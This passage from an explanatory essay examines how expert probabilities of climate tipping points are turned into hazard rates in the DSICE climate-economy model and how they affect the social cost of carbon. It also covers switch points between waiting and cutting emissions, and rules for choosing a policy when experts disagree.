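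The chance of getting through one year without tipping is exp(−h), and the chance of getting through the century is the product of the yearly chances. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, so the calculation needs the sum of T(t) over the century. On a graph, that sum is the area of a triangle 100 years wide and ΔT high, which is 50ΔT. If P is the expert's probability that tipping starts by 2100, then

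1 − P = exp(−50 λ ΔT)

and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(1 − P) / (50 ΔT)

For a probability of 50 percent at 4 °C, λ is 0.693 / 200, or about 0.0035. The chance that tipping starts in a given year is then about 0.7 percent if the planet is 2 °C warmer than in 2000, and about 1.4 percent if it is 4 °C warmer. Cai and colleagues use 0.0035 as their benchmark.

### What the expert may have had in mind

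The assumption that warming follows a straight line can change λ substantially. Suppose an expert gave a probability of 25 percent for 2 °C but pictured warming reaching 2 °C in 2050 and staying there. The area under that path is 150 degree-years instead of 100, so λ should be 0.0019, but the formula gives 0.0029. The economist would overstate λ by half without either of them noticing.

Using the wrong end date can cause the same kind of error. The warming corridors in the 2005–06 survey by Kriegler and colleagues ran to 2200. If an economist treated one of the survey's probabilities as a forecast for 2100, the formula would use a triangle 100 years wide instead of the 200 years the expert had in mind, and λ would be twice as high as it should be.

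The formula and the model also start from slightly different temperatures. The formula counts warming from 2000, but the hazard in the model is zero until warming reaches 1 °C above the pre-industrial level, which Cai and colleagues took as the present temperature. Kriegler's team put the warming in 2000 at about 0.6 °C. If they were right, and the planet warms by a further 4 °C at a steady rate by 2100, the model gives no risk of tipping for the first ten years and a chance of tipping by 2100 of about 43 percent instead of 50.

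Cai and colleagues had a probability for each of six levels of warming, so proportionality itself can be checked. The last column of the table applies their benchmark of 0.0035 to every level.

| Warming from 2000 to 2100 | Experts' average probability | λ from the formula | Probability if λ is 0.0035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 12.5% | 0.0027 | 16% |
| 2 °C | 25% | 0.0029 | 30% |
| 3 °C | 37.5% | 0.0031 | 41% |
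| 4 °C | 50% | 0.0035 | 50% |
| 5 °C | 62.5% | 0.0039 | 58% |
| 6 °C | 75% | 0.0046 | 65% |

The third column rises with warming, so the experts' hazard is not proportional to warming. A single λ therefore somewhat overstates their probabilities at modest warming and somewhat understates them at extreme warming. Between 3 and 4 °C, the model's probability rises by about 9 percentage points, compared with 12.5 in the experts' average. That difference affects the social cost of carbon, which depends on how much an extra ton raises the probability.

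### Two oceanographers, two hazard rates

The formula works as well for one expert's probability as for an average. The table converts several probabilities for a warming of 4 °C, including the 0.05 and 0.60 given by the two oceanographers in the discussion of pooling.

| Probability of tipping by 2100 | λ | Chance in a year at 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.00026 | 0.05% |
| 0.325 | 0.0020 | 0.4% |
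| 0.50 | 0.0035 | 0.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.0046 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0115 | 2.3% |

The second oceanographer's probability is 12 times the first's, but her hazard rate is 18 times as high. The ratio is larger because λ depends on the probability that tipping does not start, and as that probability shrinks, each equal reduction in it requires a larger increase in λ. If an expert gives a range, each end can be converted separately, so 0.1 to 0.6 becomes 0.0005 to 0.0046. If an expert is certain that tipping will start by 2100, no finite hazard rate matches that judgement.

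Suppose the economist wants to combine the two oceanographers' judgements into one hazard rate, with equal weights. Averaging their probabilities first gives 0.325, which converts to a hazard rate of 0.0020. Converting each probability first and then averaging the hazard rates gives 0.0024, which corresponds to a probability of about 38 percent. Converting first always gives the higher result when the experts' probabilities differ.

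Someone who thinks each oceanographer equally likely to be right should use a rate of 0.0024 at the start of the century. Each year without tipping is slight evidence that the less worried one is right, so the average rate falls. If the planet has warmed by 4 °C in 2100 and tipping hasn't started, the odds are 0.95 to 0.40 in her favour and the average rate is about 0.0015. A constant rate of 0.0020 gives the right total probability of tipping by 2100. A model with one fixed λ can use this rate to match that total, but its planner never learns from the years without tipping.

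### Eight systems and a narrow range

Cai and colleagues wanted a "representative" tipping element, so they averaged probabilities for eight systems to get the 50 percent at 4 °C, which is not any expert's estimate for a single system. They took the probabilities from a 2010 review by Timothy Lenton, who helped them identify the numbers. The review summarises the Kriegler survey and other elicitations. The eight systems are Arctic summer sea ice, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon, the boreal forests, the Atlantic circulation, El Niño and the West African monsoon.

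The average of the eight probabilities is the share of the systems that one should expect to tip, so an average of 50 percent means four of the eight. The chance that at least one tips is higher, above 99 percent if the systems are independent. The model has only one tipping event. If that event represents one typical system, 50 percent is about right, but the model leaves out the other seven. If it represents all eight together, 50 percent is too low, and the damage is probably too low as well.

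Cai and colleagues recomputed their results with values of λ from 0.0025 to 0.0045 to see how much the choice mattered. These figures are from the 2015 version of the paper, four years before the journal version. Cai and colleagues don't express the range as probabilities, but at 4 °C the formula gives 39 percent for the lowest value and 59 percent for the highest.

That range is narrow compared with the experts' answers. Eight of the 11 scientists who gave Zickfeld and colleagues a probability of Atlantic circulation collapse put it below 40 percent at 4 °C. An upper probability of 0.9, which some of the survey's participants gave for Greenland, would need a λ of 0.0115 at 4 °C, two and a half times the highest value tested.

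The tested range looks much more like the third column of the first table, where λ runs from 0.0027 to 0.0046. The variation in that column comes from the poor fit between a straight-line hazard and one average opinion, and doesn't reflect how much the experts disagreed. Cai and colleagues explain that they weren't modelling any particular system and chose the range to show how the social cost of carbon responds to λ, which it does. But a 5 percent chance of collapse falls outside the range, so an oceanographer who holds that view would have good reason to ignore the results. Their formula can take her number, so they could have included it by running more cases.

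### Starting from thresholds

Experts can also judge the temperature at which a system tips, and modellers can then calculate the probability from it. In a 2022 literature review, David Armstrong McKay and his co-authors gave lowest, best and highest estimates of the threshold for each of 16 tipping elements, and stated how confident they were that each element can tip at all. These are also judgements, but the reviewers made them from published studies rather than in interviews.

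Jakob Deutloff, Hermann Held and Lenton turned estimates of tipping thresholds into probabilities in a 2025 study in Earth System Dynamics, meant to update the "somewhat outdated" figures from the Kriegler survey. For each element, they used software to choose from 17 types of curve the one that came closest to putting 5 percent of the probability below the lowest estimate, 50 percent below the best and 95 percent below the highest. They then ran a simple climate model 5,000 times for each emission path, with a different sensitivity to greenhouse gases each time, and drew a threshold for each element from its curve in every run. The probability of triggering an element is the share of runs in which the temperature passes its threshold.

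Most of the judgement is in fitting a curve to three estimates, where it is easy to miss. The lowest value in a literature review doesn't come with a percentile, so the modeller has to choose one. For the Atlantic circulation, the best estimate of the threshold is 4 °C and the lowest is 1.4 °C. With a log-normal curve, a common shape for quantities that can't be negative, the chance that the threshold lies below 2.8 °C is 21 percent if 1.4 °C is treated as the 1 percent point, 29 percent if it is the 5 percent point, and 37 percent if it is the 17 percent point. Some of the curves that Deutloff and colleagues fitted also matched the estimates poorly. The highest estimate for West Antarctica was 3 °C, but the curve's 95 percent point was 2.3 °C, so their study somewhat overstates the risk there. They accepted the misfit because the estimates were speculative anyway.

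The method also assumes that every element has a threshold somewhere. For the sudden collapse of permafrost, the review reports low confidence that one exists. The study gives a 37 percent probability that this collapse is triggered on a middle emission path. For someone who thinks there is only an even chance that permafrost can collapse in this way, the probability is half that.

The study's most prominent figure, 62 percent, is the average probability of tipping across all 16 elements on the middle path, which comes closest to current policies and has median warming of 2.8 °C in 2100. The individual probabilities run from below 10 percent for the main East Antarctic ice sheet to above 90 percent for coral reefs, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, Barents Sea ice and the abrupt thaw of permafrost. The probability for the Atlantic circulation is below 50 percent. With an average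 of 62 percent, the expected number of elements that tip is about ten, and the chance that at least one tips is above 90 percent.

The 62 percent figure also refers to a stabilised temperature, taken as the average between 2400 and 2500, rather than to 2100. It uses the stricter of the study's two counting rules, described earlier. An economist who treated 62 percent as the chance of one event by 2100, and put it into the formula with 2.2 °C of warming since 2000, would get a λ of 0.0088, two and a half times the benchmark.

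A curve for the threshold can supply a yearly chance more directly. If F(T) is the probability that the threshold lies below T, and warming rises from T₁ to T₂ in a year, the chance that tipping starts in that year is

[F(T₂) − F(T₁)] / [1 − F(T₁)]

The denominator accounts for the planet having already passed T₁ without tipping, which rules out the lower thresholds. The first of the three Atlantic curves above gives about a 0.6 percent chance of tipping for a rise from 2.00 to 2.03 °C in a year. The model of Cai and colleagues, with the benchmark λ, gives a chance of 0.35 percent at 2 °C.

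These are close, but they diverge if warming stops. At a constant 2 °C, the threshold formula gives no further risk, because the temperature reaches no new high. The hazard rate stays at 0.35 percent a year, which adds up to a 50 percent chance of tipping over the next two centuries. Cai and colleagues preferred the hazard rate because a strict threshold would start tipping as soon as the temperature reached it, even if the temperature soon fell again. That is a fair objection for slow systems like ice sheets. But the hazard rate has the opposite fault, because it makes tipping certain eventually even if the climate is held steady forever. An expert's probability for 2100 is equally consistent with both formulas, so someone has to ask the expert which one they believe.

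### How much is lost, and how fast

A model also needs the cost of tipping, and scientists' probabilities don't contain it. In the model of Cai and colleagues, the share of output that remains after climate damage is

(1 − J) / (1 + 0.0028 T²)

where T is warming above the pre-industrial level and J is the loss from tipping, which is zero until tipping starts. At 3 °C, gradual damage takes about 2.5 percent of output. If J has reached 5 percent, the total loss is 7.4 percent, and it doesn't shrink again if the planet cools.

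The benchmark final loss is 5 percent, with 2.5 and 10 percent as alternatives. Cai and colleagues describe their benchmark values as roughly the average of the opinions in the literature. Because the size of the loss is uncertain, they give it three equally likely values, about 2.3, 5 and 7.7 percent, and the planner learns which is true once tipping starts. The loss then grows in five equal steps.

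In the benchmark, these steps take 50 years on average. The estimates of transition time behind this choice, from Lenton's 2008 work, are ten years for Arctic summer sea ice and the monsoon, 50 for the two forests, 100 for the Atlantic circulation and El Niño, and more than 300 for the two ice sheets. Their average is at least 115 years, so 50 looks too short. Discounting makes it more reasonable. If output is constant, the discount rate is r and the loss grows evenly over D years, its present value as a share of an immediate loss is

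(1 − exp(−rD)) / (rD)

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a permanent loss that builds up evenly over ten years has 86 percent of the present value of the same loss arriving all at once. The share is 52 percent for a 50-year transition and 11 percent for a 300-year one. It averages about 45 percent over the eight systems, the same as for a single transition of some 60 years. Fast transitions account for most of the present value, so a representative transition time should be shorter than the plain average. A representative system is still unsuitable for studying one system in particular. For Greenland, a transition of 50 years instead of 300 makes the present value of the loss nearly five times as large.

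Some economists add the average cost of tipping to the gradual damage instead of modelling the event itself. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) breaks down the 3.12 percent loss of output at 3 °C in the 2023 version of DICE. Studies of gradual damage account for 1.62 points, tipping adds 1 point, and the remaining 0.5 is a judgement about what the studies missed. The 1 point for tipping could represent a 20 percent chance of losing 5 percent of output or a 5 percent chance of losing 20 percent. A risk-averse planner would pay more to avoid the second, but the model treats them the same because it includes only their average.

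### Asking climate scientists about economic damage

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the damage function, the formula that links warming to lost output, "the most contested object" in climate-economy modelling. In 2026 the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, for which they asked climate scientists about this link. Common Dreams reports that 68 scientists from 12 countries took part.

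The scientists agreed strongly that current damage functions understate the risk. According to the summary on Carbon Tracker's website, their main reasons were that people suffer more from local heatwaves, floods and droughts than from a change in the global average, and that losses spread between sectors and regions. The team then used the answers to build new damage functions. According to *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, they calibrated the functions separately at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 °C, added temperatures at which economies collapse, and combined several curve shapes. For 3 °C they recommend reporting a range of 44 to 88 percent of output.

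The lower end is more than 17 times the 2.5 percent that Cai and colleagues' model gives for gradual damage at that temperature. This gap is about as large as the one between the two oceanographers' hazard rates, so the economists' results could remain almost as uncertain even if research settled the probability of a collapse.

There are good reasons not to put 44 percent straight into a model, though. The range covers all climate damage, so using it for J would count the gradual part twice. It also depends on the collapse temperatures and the choice of curves, so it isn't simply a set of answers from 68 people. Altiorem notes that past disasters can't show which curve is right, because all the curves fit the record about equally badly. The participants were also asked about economies, and Net Zero Investor reports that many were reluctant to comment outside their own discipline, which the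 study's team called "an important finding itself". An oceanographer can draw on years of work on the ocean to estimate the probability of a collapse, but not to estimate the lost output.

Output may be the wrong measure in any case. The Exeter team point out that GDP leaves out deaths, displacement and ecosystem loss, and can rise after a disaster because people rebuild (quoted in Down To Earth's *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume, new report warns*). Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits any harm that doesn't reduce output. If a scientist thinks the loss of the Amazon would be a catastrophe, but not mainly an economic one, giving it a high probability can therefore have almost no effect on the model's carbon tax unless someone first decides what share of world output the forest is worth.

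## Computing the policy that follows from each belief

An economist can convert an expert's probability into a hazard rate and use a climate-economy model to compute which policy would be best if that expert were right. The economist can then repeat the calculation with another expert's probability and compare the two policies. Cai and colleagues take this approach. They say they can't determine which probabilities are correct, and instead construct "a map from the subjective beliefs of experts" to policy choices and the social cost of carbon.

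An analyst who pools experts' probabilities has to choose weights before knowing whether the weights affect the policy. If the analyst first computes the policy that follows from each expert's probabilities, they can see how much the disagreement matters. Two experts may disagree strongly about the probability of an ocean tipping point, but if their estimates imply almost the same carbon tax, the analyst doesn't need to decide between them.

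### The model

Cai and colleagues call their model DSICE (Dynamic Stochastic Integration of Climate and the Economy). At the start of each year, its imaginary planner divides output among consumption, investment and emission cuts based on nine quantities: the world's capital; the carbon in the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean; the temperatures of the air and the ocean; the level of productivity; a measure of whether productivity is in a good or a bad spell; and the stage that tipping has reached.

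Chance affects both productivity and tipping. The economists matched the good and bad spells in productivity to American consumption records from 1930 to 2008. Tipping has 16 possible states: one before it starts, plus five steps toward each of the three possible final losses described earlier. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017), a later version of the paper, describes two simulated futures. In one, tipping starts in 2146 and takes 38 years to reach the highest loss, 7.7 percent of output. In the other, it starts in 2102 and takes 69 years to reach the lowest, 2.3 percent. The social cost of carbon drops abruptly when tipping starts, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent or delay the losses that follow.

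For each belief, the computer produces a rule that gives the best decision in any year and any state of the world, so the planner's tax depends on how the future turns out. Under the benchmark belief, the social cost of carbon in 2100 ranges from about $100 to $1,700 per ton of carbon across the middle 98 percent of 10,000 simulated futures. To find the rule in the largest case, a supercomputer solved 366 billion small optimisation problems in under eight hours, using 110,688 processor cores.

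### Two attitudes that most models merge

A planner's policy depends on two attitudes as well as on beliefs about the climate. Risk aversion, written γ, is the dislike of uncertain outcomes. Willingness to shift consumption over time, written ψ, is the readiness to consume less now so that later generations, who will probably be richer, can consume more. Ordinary climate-economy models use one number for both, with γ equal to 1/ψ. Cai and colleagues use a formula by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin that separates them. Leaving out population, it is

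U = [(1 − β) c^(1 − 1/ψ) + β S^(1 − 1/ψ)]^(1 / (1 − 1/ψ))

where U is welfare from this year on, c is consumption per person this year and β, the weight on the future, is 0.985. S is the certain level of future welfare that the planner would accept in place of the uncertain one, U′:

S = [average of U′^(1 − γ)]^(1 / (1 − γ))

Suppose future welfare will be 100 or 90 with equal chances, for an average of 95. A planner with γ = 2 would accept a guaranteed 94.7 instead. A more cautious planner with γ = 10 would accept 93.7, giving up 1.3 to remove the risk, about five times as much as the first planner.

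The value of ψ affects the discount rate. Without risk, a planner discounts consumption at roughly 1.5 percent a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person divided by ψ. That growth rate is about 1.3 percent a year in the model, so the discount rate is 4.1 percent if ψ is 0.5, as in Nordhaus's DICE, and 2.4 percent if ψ is 1.5. A dollar of damage a century from now counts for about 2 cents today at the higher rate and 10 cents at the lower one.

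If one number represented both attitudes, raising risk aversion to 10 would lower ψ to 0.1 and raise the discount rate above 14 percent. A planner who worried more about a collapse would then give almost no weight to the century in which it might occur. Using a separate number for each attitude avoids this side effect.

Cai and colleagues use γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 as their benchmark, mainly because these values help explain the extra return investors demand for holding risky shares. Estimates of ψ vary widely, and some are below 1. It is also debatable whether a government should have the attitudes of stock-market investors.

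### How much tipping adds

The figures in this table are from the 2015 paper. They are social costs per ton of carbon emitted in 2005, with γ = 10 wherever there is any risk.

| ψ | Economic growth | No tipping | Benchmark tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Certain | $37 | $52 |
| 1.5 | Certain | $94 | $189 |
| 1.5 | Uncertain | $61 | $125 |

The paper reports a fivefold increase by comparing $189 with $38, the rounded figure its text gives for DICE without tipping. But the $189 figure reflects different preferences as well as tipping. Raising ψ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the cost to $94 even without tipping, which accounts for about $56 of the $151 increase. With ψ at DICE's value of 0.5, tipping adds only $15.

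The 2017 version makes the fairer comparison. It puts the social cost of carbon at $188 with tipping and $94 with the same preferences but no tipping, so tipping doubles the cost rather than multiplying it by five. With uncertain growth, the cost is $124 with tipping, about twice the $61 without it. Cai and Lontzek published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019. The 2015 abstract stated that economic and climate risks substantially increase the social cost of carbon, but the published abstract states only that they substantially affect it.

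The more careful wording fits the results, because uncertain growth alone lowers the cost from $94 to $61. A highly risk-averse planner gives great weight to futures with lower growth than expected. In those futures the world produces and emits less, and a poorer generation needs capital more than a slightly cooler climate. With unlimited risk aversion, the planner acts as if productivity were certain to keep falling, and the cost is $45.

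When the risk is one of tipping, by contrast, greater risk aversion always raises the cost of carbon, Cai (2020) reports in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*. Cutting emissions makes tipping less likely, so the planner can use cuts as insurance. Cai and colleagues measured this by comparing simulations in which nobody cuts emissions. Tipping adds almost nothing to average damage before 2050 and at most 40 percent, late in the 2100s, but it raises the cost of a ton emitted in 2005 by 60 percent. The planner effectively discounts the damage from that ton at 2.4 percent a year with tipping and 3.7 percent without it.

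The benchmark belief is that tipping has a 50 percent chance by 2100 if the planet warms by 4 °C. Under the best policy for that belief, warming peaks at about 2 °C and there is a 25 percent chance that tipping will have started by 2150. The second probability is lower because the policy prevents much of the warming that the first one assumes.

### Reading the map

In the 2015 paper, the runs with tipping but certain growth cover 2,430 combinations. Three hazard rates, three sizes of loss, three degrees of uncertainty about the loss and three transition times make 81 descriptions of tipping, and the economists ran each with 30 pairs of values for γ and ψ. In 2017 they used 1,620 combinations, leaving out the most extreme values of γ.

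They also ran selected cases with uncertain growth, which are the easiest to read. Each row in the table below is a belief about tipping, and each column is a pair of attitudes. All costs are per ton of carbon.

| Belief about tipping | ψ 0.5, γ 2 | ψ 0.5, γ 10 | ψ 1.5, γ 2 | ψ 1.5, γ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 0.0035, loss 5%, 50 years | $55 | $112 | $155 | $116 |
| Hazard 0.0045 | $59 | $123 | $170 | $128 |
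| Loss 10% | $73 | $189 | $236 | $191 |
| Transition of 5 years | $63 | $133 | $175 | $136 |
| All three changes | $102 | $293 | $318 | $274 |

Someone who wants to use the table picks the column that matches their own attitudes and then compares the rows. In the last column, raising the hazard rate moves the cost from $116 to $128, and doubling the loss moves it to $191. (The $116 is lower than the $125 quoted earlier because these runs assume that the planner knows the size of the loss.)

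Comparing $128 with $191 understates how much the probability matters, because the hazard rate rose by 29 percent while the loss rose by 100 percent. If the trend continued, doubling the hazard rate would bring the cost to between $150 and $160. The loss would still matter more, but by a much smaller margin.

The disagreements also compound. In the last column, the three changes add $12, $75 and $20 when made separately, a total of $107, but $158 when made together. The choice of hazard rate therefore matters more when the assumed damage is larger. In the runs where growth is certain, moving from the lowest hazard rate to the highest raises the cost by only $9, from $111 to $120, if tipping takes 2.5 percent of output over 200 years. If it takes 10 percent within five years, the same move raises the cost by $116, from $364 to $480. Oceanographers therefore need a rough idea of the damage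 before they can judge whether narrowing their probabilities is worth the effort.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters mainly to planners who are averse to risk. In the bottom row, replacing a certain 10 percent loss with equal chances of 2.25, 10 or 17.75 percent raises the cost from $274 to $354 if γ is 10, but only from $318 to $331 if γ is 2. Cai and colleagues suggest using such differences to estimate how much learning more about the damage would be worth to society.

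### Two oceanographers on the map

The tested hazard rates correspond to probabilities between about 39 and 59 percent at 4 °C, so the oceanographer who gives a probability of 0.05 falls outside the tested range. Linear interpolation gives a rough estimate of the cost her probability implies. With uncertain growth and benchmark attitudes, the cost is $61 if tipping is impossible and $116 at a hazard rate of 0.0035. Her rate is 0.00026, which gives about $65. Her colleague's probability of 0.60 corresponds to a rate just above 0.0045 and a cost of about $129.

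The two scientists' probabilities differ by a factor of twelve, but the resulting costs of carbon differ only by a factor of two, at about $18 and $35 per ton of CO2. The gap is modest partly because both costs include the same $61 per ton of carbon for everything other than tipping. If both scientists expected tipping to reduce output by 10 percent instead of 5, the gap would grow from $64 to at least $120 per ton of carbon.

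In the table's first row, a planner with γ = 2 pays $55 if ψ is 0.5 and $155 if ψ is 1.5. That $100 gap is larger than the gap between the two oceanographers, and research on the Atlantic could not eliminate it.

The cost may not keep rising with the probability. If P is the chance that tipping starts by 2100 and λ is the corresponding hazard rate parameter, then one extra degree of warming lasting for one year raises P by about

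λ × (1 − P)

For warming of 4 °C, this is 0.17 percentage points for an expert at 0.50, 0.18 for one at 0.60 and 0.12 for one at 0.90. The expert at 0.90 thinks tipping will probably happen anyway, so an extra ton changes the probability less. This calculation ignores the value of delaying a collapse, which DSICE includes, so the full model might still give the highest cost for that expert. The published runs don't show whether it would, because the expert's hazard rate is far above the highest one tested.

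Finding the policies for the remaining beliefs is mainly a computing problem. Cai recommends solving the model for a small, well-chosen set of cases and approximating the rest. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (May 2026) applies neural networks to climate-economy models with too many variables for standard grids, and includes a method for showing how the social cost of carbon changes with uncertain assumptions.

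### Switch points

A tax can vary smoothly with the belief behind it, but many decisions are a choice between two options. Suppose a government can either wait or make strong cuts in emissions. A collapse would cost 20, in trillions of dollars of present value, say. Strong cuts cost 4 and halve the probability of a collapse. If p is the probability without them, the expected costs are

waiting: 20p

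cutting: 4 + 10p

The two are equal when p is 0.4. Below that waiting is cheaper, and above it cutting is. This value is the switch point.

| Probability without cuts | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of cutting | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 0.325 | 6.5 | 7.25 | Wait |
| 0.40 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 0.60 | 12 | 10 | Cut |

The first oceanographer's belief supports waiting and her colleague's supports cutting, so their disagreement matters to this decision. Many other disagreements between experts would not affect it. Eight of the 11 answers that Zickfeld and colleagues collected for 4 °C were below 0.4, and all eight, including the three zeros, lead to the same policy for this government. A study that raised an expert's probability from 0.05 to 0.30 would be a major scientific result but would not change the policy, while a study that raised it from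 0.38 to 0.42 would reverse the policy.

The general formula is

switch point = cost of the cuts / (share of the risk they remove × loss from a collapse)

or 4 / (0.5 × 20) in the example. The loss and the effectiveness of the cuts matter as much as their price. If a collapse would cost 100, the switch point falls to 0.08. If it would cost less than 8, the switch point is above 1 and the cuts don't pay even when a collapse is certain.

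Switch points also show when the choice of pooling rule matters. The linear pool of the two oceanographers' probabilities is 0.325 and the logarithmic pool is 0.22. Both are below the switch point of 0.4, so both support waiting. But if a collapse would cost 30, the switch point is 0.27, and the linear pool supports cutting while the logarithmic pool supports waiting. In that case, an analyst who reports only one pooled probability is also choosing the policy.

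Analysts can use the social cost of carbon in the same way. A regulation that removes carbon at $50 a ton passes the test at both oceanographers' values, $65 and $129, and one that removes it at $150 a ton fails at both. The result depends on which oceanographer is right only if the regulation's cost falls between their two values. For a regulation that costs $100 a ton, the result changes at a probability between 0.35 and 0.4 at 4 °C.

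A government can't choose a policy from a switch point alone when the experts' probabilities fall on both sides of it, or when a single expert's range, such as 0.1 to 0.6, includes it. It also needs a rule for choosing under disagreement.

### Other estimates

Economists have since added tipping to their models in different ways, with results ranging from almost no effect to an eightfold increase. The studies at the two extremes count different things.

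The lowest estimate covers a single event, the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet, which Nordhaus (2019) found adds less than 5 percent to the social cost of carbon. Most of the loss would come centuries from now, so discounting makes its present value small. An expert who is nearly certain that Greenland will melt can therefore favour the same carbon tax today as someone who doubts it.

The highest estimate comes from a 2016 model by Cai, Lenton and Lontzek of five interacting tipping points, with probabilities and interactions taken from the survey by Kriegler and colleagues. Undark's *What's the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016) reports their result as $116 per ton, against the $36 that the US government used. Both figures are per ton of CO2, so this $116 is more than three times as high as the $116 per ton of *carbon* in the map. Their own starting point was $15, but part of the near-eightfold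 rise comes from a change in the planner's preferences, as does part of the fivefold increase in the 2015 paper.

Two other DSICE studies tested the model's treatment of damage. Lontzek and colleagues (2015) found that the prospect of an uncertain tipping point raises the optimal carbon tax by about half. According to Cai and colleagues, that study also shows that a steeper damage curve can't reproduce the effect of random tipping. Cai, Judd, Lenton and others found that even tipping that harms only things without a market price, such as ecosystems, could raise the tax substantially. Their method lets a climate scientist who fears for the Amazon, but doesn't expect a large loss of output, include that concern in the model.

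Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, combined published models of eight tipping points. They estimate that together the eight raise the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent, with roughly a 10 percent chance that they more than double it. Thawing permafrost and the release of methane frozen under the sea floor contribute most. Dietz and colleagues call most of their numbers "probable underestimates", because the literature still leaves out some tipping points, interactions and kinds of harm.

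In that study, a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation slightly lowers the social cost of carbon, because the cooling it brings to Europe offsets some of the warming. If this were correct, oceanographers who thought a collapse more likely would support a lower carbon tax. Few oceanographers would accept that, since a shutdown would also shift rainfall and raise sea levels along some coasts. Analysts have to establish whether a slowdown increases or reduces total damage before they can use its probability to set a tax.

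Moore, Drupp and their co-authors trained a statistical model on the published estimates, then used it to generate a distribution that reflects experts' views on model structure and discounting. The mean is $284 per ton of CO2, and the 5 to 95 percent range is $32 to $874. This gives a government one distribution to work with, but unlike the map, it doesn't let a reader who disagrees with the experts about tipping look up the value that follows from a different belief.

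*CO2 as a Risky Asset*, a 2024 paper that applies methods from finance, concludes much as DSICE does that the risk of high long-term damage justifies strict near-term cuts. But all of these policies assume some cooperation. *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (Cai, Brock and colleagues, 2019) divides the world into a northern region and a region covering the tropics and the south. When each region pursues only its own interest, both set much lower carbon taxes than a single planner would. The DSICE map gives the best policy for a world planner, and a national government that considers only its own losses would find lower numbers in every cell.

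### Do the models understate damage or invent it?

Critics dispute the damage figures for both gradual warming and tipping. For gradual warming, DSICE uses Nordhaus's curve, which takes about 4 percent of output at 4 °C. Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern assumed 50 percent at the same temperature in a 2015 study. The range for tipping is also cautious. The map covers average losses of 2.5 to 10 percent of output, while Chris Hope's model, one of the three behind the US government's 2010 estimate, allows for 5 to 25 percent. Hope's central value of 15 percent is outside the map's range. Cai and colleagues deliberately chose moderate losses to show that the cost of carbon can be high without a catastrophe.

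DSICE may count part of the loss twice, because it adds tipping losses to Nordhaus's damage curve, which already includes an allowance for catastrophes.

A more basic objection is that nobody has measured what any of these events would cost. The economist Robert Pindyck considers such models so flawed that they mislead. Geoffrey Heal thinks they can help people understand how a complex system behaves but cannot provide accurate numbers. Cai cites both and replies that a government often has to choose a number anyway, such as the size of a carbon tax. Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* makes a similar point about the Dietz study, calling any such estimate "somewhat faux-precise" but better than none.

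Heal's distinction suits the map well. The map's comparisons, such as that a dispute about probability matters little when the loss is small and slow, are reasonable to trust because they come from the structure of the problem and hold across many cases. The dollar figures are less trustworthy. Cai and colleagues report that tipping raised the cost in every case they ran, but tipping in their model can only reduce output, so this result isn't independent evidence that the risk is expensive.

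### What governments use

The US government's 2010 estimate combined three models, including DICE and Hope's, and had a median of $51 per ton of carbon, or about $14 per ton of CO2. Cai and colleagues criticised it for ignoring abrupt climate changes, which is slightly too harsh because DICE and Hope's model both make some allowance for catastrophes. But the calculation included no planner who could reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so it left out the insurance value that accounts for much of the increase in DSICE.

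Later estimates are much higher, mainly because of lower discount rates and newer studies of gradual damage. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) estimated $185 per ton of CO2 in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2*, and the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 update was about $190. The agency acknowledged that its models left out most tipping events. The estimate in the synthesis by Moore, Drupp and their co-authors is higher than every official value, including the agency's.

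In January 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the interagency group responsible for the American estimate and withdrew its figures. Later that year the Department of Energy published a critical review of climate science. Its economics chapter, *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025), argues that the economic effects of warming are too small to justify aggressive emissions cuts. On the map, this view is closest to DICE's preferences with no tipping, where the cost is $37 per ton of carbon, or about $10 per ton of CO2. Someone who thinks tipping is very unlikely or would do little damage could consistently hold this view, but the experts Kriegler and colleagues surveyed mostly did not consider tipping very unlikely at high levels of warming.

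Britain, by contrast, has based its official carbon values since 2009 on the estimated cost of meeting emission targets, not on the damage that a ton of emissions does. Dietz and Samuel Fankhauser argued in 2010 that this method will often give more consistent prices when a government already has a target. Under this method, an expert's probability of a collapse can affect the carbon value only indirectly, by influencing how strict a target Parliament sets.

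## Choosing one policy when the experts still disagree

Economists and decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing one policy when the experts' probabilities fall on both sides of a switch point. These rules treat disagreement differently, so they can lead to different policies from the same set of probabilities.

### Four rules for the same two beliefs

The government in the earlier example can wait, at an expected cost of 20p, or make strong cuts in emissions, at an expected cost of 4 + 10p. Here p is the probability that the Atlantic circulation collapses without cuts, and costs are in trillions of dollars. The sceptical oceanographer puts p at 0.05 and the worried one at 0.60.

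| Policy | Expected cost if p is 0.05 | Expected cost if p is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 12 |
| Cut | 4.5 | 10 |

Write C(a, pᵢ) for the expected cost of policy a if expert i is right, and wᵢ for the weight the government gives that expert. A government that averages beliefs chooses the policy with the smallest

Σ wᵢ C(a, pᵢ)

If the government weights the two probabilities equally, waiting has an expected cost of 6.5 and cutting 7.25, so it waits. Averaging the probabilities to 0.325 first gives the same result. Economists call this rule subjective expected utility when they measure outcomes in welfare instead of money.

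A government that guards against the worst belief chooses the policy with the smallest

maxᵢ C(a, pᵢ)

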